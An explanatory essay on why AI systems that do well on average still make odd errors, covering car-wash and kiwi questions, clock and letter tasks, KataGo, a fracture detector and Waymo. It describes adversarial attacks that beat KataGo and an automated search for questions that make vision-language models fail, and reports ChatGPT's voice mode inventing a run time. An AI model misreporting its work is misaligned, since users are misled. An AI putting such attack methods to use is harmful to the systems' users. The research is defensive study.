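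Tools help models less with pictures than with letters. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images and let them run code and inspect the images. In November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60 percent to 59. Mistakes on these specialist questions aren't foolish, but they show that a model can enlarge and measure a picture and still misunderstand it.

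### Rewards that a program can check

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, the method calculates each attempt's advantage:

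advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this formula. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

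If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method works best on problems that the model solves some of the time. It has little effect on a question that the model gets right 99 percent of the time, because only about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a failure. A developer trying to use computing time efficiently would probably leave such questions out, even though the model occasionally makes foolish errors on them.

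According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks that automating a task with this kind of training depends on whether somebody can verify the result, not on whether they can specify how to do it. Code can be checked with tests that it either passes or fails. Good writing and business advice have no such check, so he expects slower progress there.

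Models can probably improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they don't always do so. Letter counting and clock reading are as easy to check as mathematics, and a short program could produce millions of examples of either, with answers. Yet models remained poor at both while they improved at much harder problems. Developers also have to decide that a task is worth rewarding. Companies have commercial reasons to choose programming, while few customers pay for help with reading a clock.

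Illingworth attributes the progress on clocks to ClockBench, which gave developers a target. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show that developers trained their models on clocks. Models could also have improved at reading clocks because they became better at processing images in general.

How uneven this training makes a model depends on whether skills carry over to tasks that were never rewarded. The o1-preview results suggest that some do, since the model was far better than GPT-4 at forming acronyms from second letters, which a developer is unlikely to have rewarded. The clock scores of Qwen's two versions suggest that others do not. But the models in each comparison differ in several respects, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the rewards.

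Comparing one model before and after training is more informative. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using reinforcement learning on clocks whose times were evenly spread. The share of real clock photographs for which the model answered "10:10" fell from 23.7 to 3.4 percent. The training corrected a habit, but the model did not necessarily read more clocks correctly. The same kind of comparison could show whether mathematics training carries over to tasks that the model has not practised.

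### Free products and paid ones

AI seems brilliant to some people and foolish to others partly because they use different products. In April 2026, Karpathy described two groups of people who misunderstand each other. One has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and laughed at the mistakes. The other uses the strongest paid models for professional programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy argued that both can be right, because OpenAI's voice mode gets very simple questions wrong while its best paid coding model can spend an hour reorganising a large program.

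R&D World reports one such mistake, in which a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a known issue and said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The lack of a timer doesn't explain why the model invented a time instead of saying that it couldn't time the run.

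Differences between products do not explain all foolish errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary questions, is a paid flagship, and the model that scored 66.7 percent on ClockBench was running at its Max setting. Showing that one system is uneven requires an impressive result and a foolish one from the same model with the same settings and tools.

### Whether a fix repairs the ability

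The most advanced models now answer the "strawberry" question correctly. As with GPT-3's published mistakes, a correct answer now is weak evidence that the underlying ability has improved. A newer model could have learned the answer "three" from web pages about the mistake, even if no one tried to correct it.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows leading models from November 2025 failing on slight variants of the question. An extra r and an added parenthesis were enough to make Gemini fail. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The variants came from deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they don't show how often models fail. Screenshots of answers also can't establish what the models were trained on.

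A better test changes the question so that the memorised answer is wrong:

| Question | A model that learned the answer | A model that learned to count |
|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | 3, correct | 3, correct |
| r's in "strawberrry" | 3, wrong | 4, correct |
| r's in "strawbery" | 3, wrong | 2, correct |
| Letters in invented words | No better than before | Better than before |

The test should include many such questions and repeat each one. People should take it too, because they also overlook misspellings when they read quickly.

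A fix can also improve a model's performance on similar inputs but not on less familiar ones. In the *IEEE Internet Computing* study, researchers trained models on 5,000 computer-generated clocks. According to Stanford HAI, the models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Javier Conde, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that developers need to train and test models on varied inputs.

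Larni and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared models of different sizes. The smallest Qwen3.5 model gave the correct length of a string 69.8 percent of the time, and the largest did so 95.8 percent of the time. But when asked to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a long text, the largest model succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time. This shows that success on short strings doesn't guarantee success on long ones, though the failure isn't foolish, because people would find the task tedious too.

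Human testers tend to try variants of the mistakes they already know. Jain and colleagues automated the search by training one model to ask picture questions that another model would answer incorrectly. The first model earned a reward for each valid question that produced an error, and a larger one if the question differed from those that had already produced errors. Running a search like this before and after a fix could show whether errors had become rarer or had only moved to other questions. The method still needs human checks, because people agreed with the automatic judge's assessment of the answers only 75 percent of the time.

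## Questions whose wording points to the wrong answer

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four chatbots told him to walk, even though he needed to drive to get the car there.

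Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away doesn't mention that the car must be there, since everybody knows it. They do mention the distance, and for most errands, such as a trip to a bakery, 50 metres is a good reason to walk. Asking "walk or drive?" also suggests that either would work.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a company that offers many AI models through one service, asked 53 of them the question. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that on a single run 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". The typical reason given for "walk", the wrong answer, was that walking such a short distance was more efficient and better for the environment.

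Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving, but on the bad argument that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. When Opper asked it ten more times, its answers repeated the argument every time but recommended walking.

Opper ran all the models ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 chose "drive" every time. Another 15 models did so sometimes, and 33 never did. Over all 530 runs, 20 percent of the answers were "drive", compared with 21 percent on the single run. Wunderlich says the results got worse, but only because he now required ten correct answers instead of one.

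Ten runs are too few to sort the models reliably. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of a perfect score, and one that is right 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of scoring zero. The list also mixed flagship models with older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o, so 42 out of 53 doesn't describe the best AI of early 2026. Opper also has a commercial interest, since the article promotes its tools for giving models better context. But it published the raw answers, so others can check the count.

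The company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and two options, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Wunderlich says people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by his own scores the number is 46, because the other seven were right at least 80 percent of the time.

Wunderlich also says that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's figure shows how often one model got the same question right over repeated runs, while the human figure is the share of people who got it right when asked once. The 28.5 percent who chose "walk" might have chosen it every time, and some may have tapped a button without reading. A control question with an obvious answer would have helped to identify careless responses, but he doesn't report one. If the human figure is taken at face value, this is not a foolish error in the strict sense, because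 more than a quarter of people made it too.

### How newer models answer

Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, recorded 22 answers of "walk" and 12 of "drive". In Opper's second poll, 28 of 44 votes were for "walk". The polls used different sets of models from the original test, so they can't show how much models have improved.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) provides better evidence. In July 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 100 everyday choices, each with an unstated requirement. In 16 of these, something had to be at the destination, like the car in the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 right on every attempt. GPT-5.4 was right on them only 47 percent of the time, even though it scored 100 percent on the other four kinds of requirement, such as a shop being open or a load being light enough to carry. These tests predate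 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Newer models do much worse on questions designed to defeat them. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,145 questions with impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question included numbers that made it look like an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5 percent.

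Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, so those figures are not everyday failure rates. The researchers also counted a response as a failure if it pointed out the problem but then carried on with the task, as GPT-5.5 did 21.7 percent of the time. Someone who read that warning might not find the answer foolish.

### Separating the distance from the goal

Li and colleagues also examined what led models to the wrong answer. They gave six openly downloadable models the question in six phrasings, with the car wash 100 metres away. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they recorded how probable it considered each of the two answers and calculated a score:

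score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model favours walking, and all six models had positive scores in every phrasing. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in favour of walking, to 13.8, or about a million to one.

The researchers then replaced one part of the question at a time. They changed the goal from getting the car washed to buying a coffee, or the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how far the score moved in either direction:

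ratio = change in score from replacing the distance / change in score from replacing the goal

The ratio should be close to zero for a model that reasons correctly, because replacing the goal should reverse its answer and replacing the distance should make no difference. The actual ratios ranged from 8.7 to 38, so replacing the distance had far more effect than replacing the goal.

However, the size of the ratio depends on the replacements. Changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is extreme, and it can't be measured on the same scale as changing a car wash to a coffee. A revised version of the paper adds a seventh model and gives separate ratios for two milder replacements, a blank and a vaguer phrase such as "not far from my home".

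| Model | Phrasings answered correctly | Ratio with a blank | Ratio with a vaguer phrase | Ratio with an opposite phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 of 6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 6 | 37.1 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 of 6 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 of 6 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
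| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The original ratios, which ranged from 8.7 to 38, all came from the opposite phrases. With a vaguer phrase, the distance and the goal had nearly equal effects on Qwen3.5-27B. A high ratio also doesn't always go with a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 4.2 with opposite phrases but answered every phrasing correctly. Li and colleagues now treat the ratios only as a qualitative ranking.

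In another of their experiments, which is easier to interpret, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A model that took the errand into account should favour driving to the car wash at any distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, with correlations between the two curves ranging from 0.80 to 0.97.

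The goal did have some influence. Qwen3-8B began to favour driving at 200 metres for the car wash and at 1 kilometre for the coffee shop. But it should have favoured driving to the car wash at any distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash from the shortest distance onwards.

The models had to answer without writing anything first, so these scores measure something closer to a first guess than a considered reply. Qwen3.5-27B failed all six phrasings, but it was right 78.3 percent of the time when it could write out its answers to similar questions. The set-up also mattered for GPT-OSS-120B, which was right on only one of ten runs in Opper's test.

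### Which changes to the prompt helped

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that slight hints, such as emphasis on "my car", raised average accuracy from 59.2 to 74.5 percent. They also compared questions that had an unstated requirement with versions rewritten to remove it, but the rewriting often changed too much. For example, a question about getting a car washed became one about collecting a gift card from the car wash counter.

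For the July tests, the researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of closely matched questions, in which changing one fact reverses the right answer. Adding a clause stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80.4 to 96.7 percent and GPT-5.4's from 91.6 to 97.0 percent. A control clause of similar length and grammar changed no model's accuracy by more than about two points. The models could evidently use the requirement when the question stated it, but didn't always supply it when the question left it out.

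The pairs also revealed the opposite mistake:

| | Correct when the requirement applies | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 90.2% |

All ten models did worse when the requirement was absent, because they often chose the more laborious option when it was unnecessary. This weakens the car wash question as a test, since a model that always said "drive" would pass it. The human scores are inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

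General advice helped much less than stating the requirement. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. In 12 tests specified in advance, they measured whether each instruction made a model better at telling the two versions of a question apart. The only reliable improvement was a gain of 4.1 points when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

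Such advice can raise a model's overall score while making it worse on some questions. On the researchers' earlier set of questions, listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score by 6.6 points but lowered its score by 9.9 points on the questions where the requirement applied.

An instruction that works on its own may also stop working in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt consisted of a structured reasoning method called STAR. When the same method was part of a longer prompt written for a real product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

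### The smaller kiwis

Unnecessary details can mislead models in arithmetic too. The Apple study *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added such details to primary-school problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

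Every model tested did worse on these problems. The accuracy of the small model Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 percent, and o1-preview's also fell significantly. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail didn't generally restore their accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were matching problems to patterns from their training, where a remark like the one about the small kiwis often calls for subtraction. They also suggested that current language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

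The study also made 50 variants of each of 100 ordinary problems by changing the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals. Statistical criticism of the study has focused on this result. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a post about testing standards, used the paper as a case study and identified gaps in its analysis.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that accounts for the dependence between variants of the same problem. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8.

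A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially when the test has only 100 underlying problems. But the reanalysis undermines general conclusions about reasoning that are drawn from small drops in many models. It doesn't affect the kiwi result, because Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant details. They also tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

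*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses the kiwi result and quotes the original study's figures for GPT-4o, a fall from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. Apple had not released the problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the whole set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop similar to the original.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant, and kept only 117 problems. On these, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. According to the post, the models had reasonably assumed in the other problems that a detail was there for a reason. In one of those problems, the added detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

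The argument fits the basketball problem better than the kiwi problem, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. A second model checking the same problems kept 36 percent instead of 12 percent, but the drop in accuracy was still indistinguishable from zero. The rerun shows that these models can ignore plainly irrelevant details, but not how they would do on Apple's own problems.

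### Questions that mislead people

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect the results of a pupil who understood mathematics to vary so much when only the names in a problem changed. But they did not test any pupils, and psychologists have found that people also get simple questions wrong when the wording suggests a wrong answer.

The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that more than half of students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did more than 80 percent at less selective universities.

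Those error rates are well above the 28.5 percent of people who chose "walk" in Rapidata's survey. The groups and questions differed, so the figures don't show which question is harder. Even so, people with considerable ability can evidently fail a question that has a one-line solution.

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. It depends on the wrong name being similar enough in meaning to the right one, and people readily notice the mistake if the question names Nixon instead.

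In all of these cases, the wording suggests an answer before anyone has checked whether it fits. Both people and models can also fail to use something they know. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then chose "walk". Wu and colleagues found that models that had gone along with an impossible task could often state the relevant fact when asked about it separately. They describe the knowledge as "suppressed" by the task, but their result shows only that the models could state the fact in answer to a different question.

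The cause of the misleading habit is also uncertain. *BrainBench* (2026), in which models averaged 40 percent on brainteasers with unstated physical requirements, suggests that models have learned from many examples that people walk to nearby places. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models favour likely answers, but *BrainBench* infers the cause only from the models' mistakes.

Li and colleagues changed the wording and observed the answers, and they do not claim to know what happened inside the models. The resemblance to human error is therefore in behaviour. Kahneman explained the bat-and-ball error as a quick intuition that people fail to check, but a model's preference for "walk" doesn't show that it has separate quick and careful ways of thinking.

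These studies also don't establish whether the same questions mislead people and models. Error consistency could measure that, but only on questions that some people get wrong. Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. This makes the right answers more reliable but leaves very few human errors to compare with the models' errors.

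## Strong averages and blind spots in Go, X-rays and driving

Language models handle thousands of kinds of task, so it is not surprising that they do some badly. But a system built for a single job can also have blind spots, even if it does that job better than people. Go programs, fracture detectors and driverless cars are useful examples because each does one job, and researchers can compare its average results with its recorded failures.

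### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines positions that could follow. Users can make the program stronger by having it examine more positions, known as visits, per move.

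Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict the replies to its moves. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker never became good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

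The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. Novices can easily learn to defend against this. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, when each move would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

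Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs the same way.

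The attacking program was less adaptable than Pelrine. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Leela Zero therefore shared KataGo's weakness, but exploiting it there took some understanding of how the method worked.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a different weakness by training an attacker that got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. A simple rule against early passing fixed this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. The weakness involving the encircled group has been much harder to fix because KataGo misjudges the position itself, and no simple rule covers that.

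### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the encirclement was under way. By May 2023, a new version beat the original attacker in all 50 test games at just 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker used a slightly different encirclement to win 47 percent of games, even when the new version played at 4,096 visits.

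Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which a copy of KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 percent of games, given enough search. New attackers still found ways to encircle its stones:

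| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Copy after nine rounds | New attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

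The win rates in different rows are not directly comparable because the amount of search varies. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the new attacker in the last row won far less reliably when the defender searched more. But it needed less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore miss the shape of a large ring. The researchers replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This version reached professional strength but still lost to encirclement.

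The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that make the same misjudgement, so they don't exploit it. This resembles the gaps in training coverage that Gans modelled, but missing examples can't be the whole explanation, since the defended programs had trained on many encircled groups. The networks apparently learned to handle the particular kinds of ring they had practised, whereas a person who learns to recognise one can recognise others. The latest KataGo version tested was from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions defend themselves.

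Researchers found the Go failures by deliberately searching for them. The 97.3 percent win rate comes from games against an opponent that steers every game towards the same weakness. The error must be extremely rare in ordinary play, because many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games is unlikely to encounter it, but a website that lets strangers play KataGo for prizes has a serious problem, because anyone can now learn the method.

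### A fracture detector in emergency departments

Patients don't choose their injuries to confuse a computer, so the errors of a medical system in ordinary use are a better guide to how often it fails. *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* describes a hip-fracture detector that emergency doctors used from March to August 2019. The detector was correct on 92.67 percent of 587 X-rays. The doctors could also use it as an aid and then make their own diagnosis, which raised accuracy to 97.10 percent. The published percentages imply the following numbers of errors:

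| | Detector alone | Doctors with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures, out of 267 | 24 | 2 |
| False alarms, out of 320 normal X-rays | 19 | 15 |
| All errors, out of 587 | 43 | 17 |

The doctors disagreed with the detector on 26 X-rays, and the number of errors fell by 26, so it seems the doctors were right every time they disagreed. They caught 26 of the detector's 43 errors, or 60 percent.

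The other 17 errors are harder to interpret. The doctors may have found those X-rays difficult too, or the detector's wrong answer may have influenced them. To tell which, researchers would need each doctor to make a diagnosis before seeing the detector's output.

The detector missed 24 of 267 fractures, or 9.0 percent, and the study's margin of error puts the true figure between about 6 and 13 percent. The share of fractures missed is normally called the false-negative rate, but the study uses that term for a different figure, 7.33 percent, which is the share of all X-rays that the detector got wrong. These results are from 2019 and don't show how newer detectors perform.

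### What an overall accuracy figure can hide

The doctors recognised 22 of the 24 missed fractures, but that doesn't make the misses foolish, because most people can't read an X-ray at all. For a medical system, the closest equivalent to a foolish error is missing a fracture that any trained doctor would spot immediately. The total doesn't show how many of the misses were like that, because a faint crack and a bone that is plainly out of place count equally.

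An audit can look for such errors by examining each miss and grouping the misses by the type of fracture, the patient's condition and the quality of the image. A rare group can have a very high error rate without much effect on the total. Suppose that 1 percent of hip fractures are of an unusual kind, and that a detector misses half of those but only 3 percent of the others. Its overall miss rate is:

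0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.47%

That is barely worse than 3 percent. A test with 267 fractures would contain about three of the unusual kind, and the detector would probably miss one or two of them. One or two misses are too few to show whether the detector has a blind spot or missed those fractures by chance. An auditor who suspected a blind spot would have to test the detector on many more X-rays of that kind, collected from hospital archives, for example.

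Such a test would measure the error rate within the group. To work out how often patients are affected, the auditor would also need to know how common the group is. In the example, the miss rate for unusual fractures is 50 percent, but they account for only 5 misses in every 1,000 fractures, compared with about 30 for the other fractures. The hospital might still work on the unusual fractures first if missing them does more harm, or if doctors don't expect those misses and so don't check.

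Some evaluations leave out the images most likely to cause odd errors. In the emergency departments, the researchers excluded 45 of 632 tests because the image was poor, showed a child or was the wrong type of scan, such as a chest X-ray. The exclusions make sense for measuring how well the detector finds adult hip fractures. But staff had submitted those images during normal work, so the 92.67 percent accuracy does not cover everything the detector received. If the detector had failed on all 45, its accuracy would have been 86 percent.

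*An open source convolutional neural network to detect and localize distal radius fractures*, a study of wrist X-rays, reports that fracture detectors had matched or beaten radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons in several studies, but that few had been tested well on outside data. This study also excluded poor-quality images, which its researchers acknowledge may have biased their results. A detector can therefore beat specialists on clean images and still be unreliable on the ones a particular hospital produces.

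### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have a much longer record of ordinary use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
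|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last row represents about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

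Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. But they were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the expected 169.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), helps to explain the smaller reduction. It found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. A car can do less to prevent a crash when the driver behind fails to brake, so Waymo's weaker result for these crashes may reflect other people's driving more than its own.

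The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, on the same kinds of road. Waymo adjusted it to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised its estimate of the human injury crash rate, because Americans fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74 percent, instead of 82.

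Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read descriptions of individual crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That was 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

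The study found a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix but only a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', although the sample was small. Waymo's later analysis found an 84 percent reduction in injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Neither analysis covers all driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, and that they often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. This makes the injury figures look better but has less effect on the 68 percent figure, which counts crashes. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. An attentive person in a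 new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat.

Even so, in both the company's analysis and the independent one, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver on city streets. The evidence of good average performance is stronger here than for most AI systems, because it comes from millions of miles of real driving and includes a comparison with human drivers.

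### Stopped school buses

During the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Texas law requires drivers to stop when a bus shows its stop signals. In 2025, the Austin school district documented 19 cases in a letter posted on the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In one case, a student was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Atlanta schools recorded six more.

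In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The recall covered software released on or after August 20, 2025, and before November 5, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. This suggests the August update may have introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, no one could have foreseen it from the cars' overall safety record in earlier years.

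The problem continued after the update. By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 cases, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on the morning of January 12.

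An empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car's software sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by another vehicle.

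The car had stopped correctly, and its software had sent the right query to a person. That person's wrong answer was the decisive mistake, though the system let it override what its own sensors had detected. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so this was not strictly a foolish error. This one case does not show that the other Waymo incidents had the same cause.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

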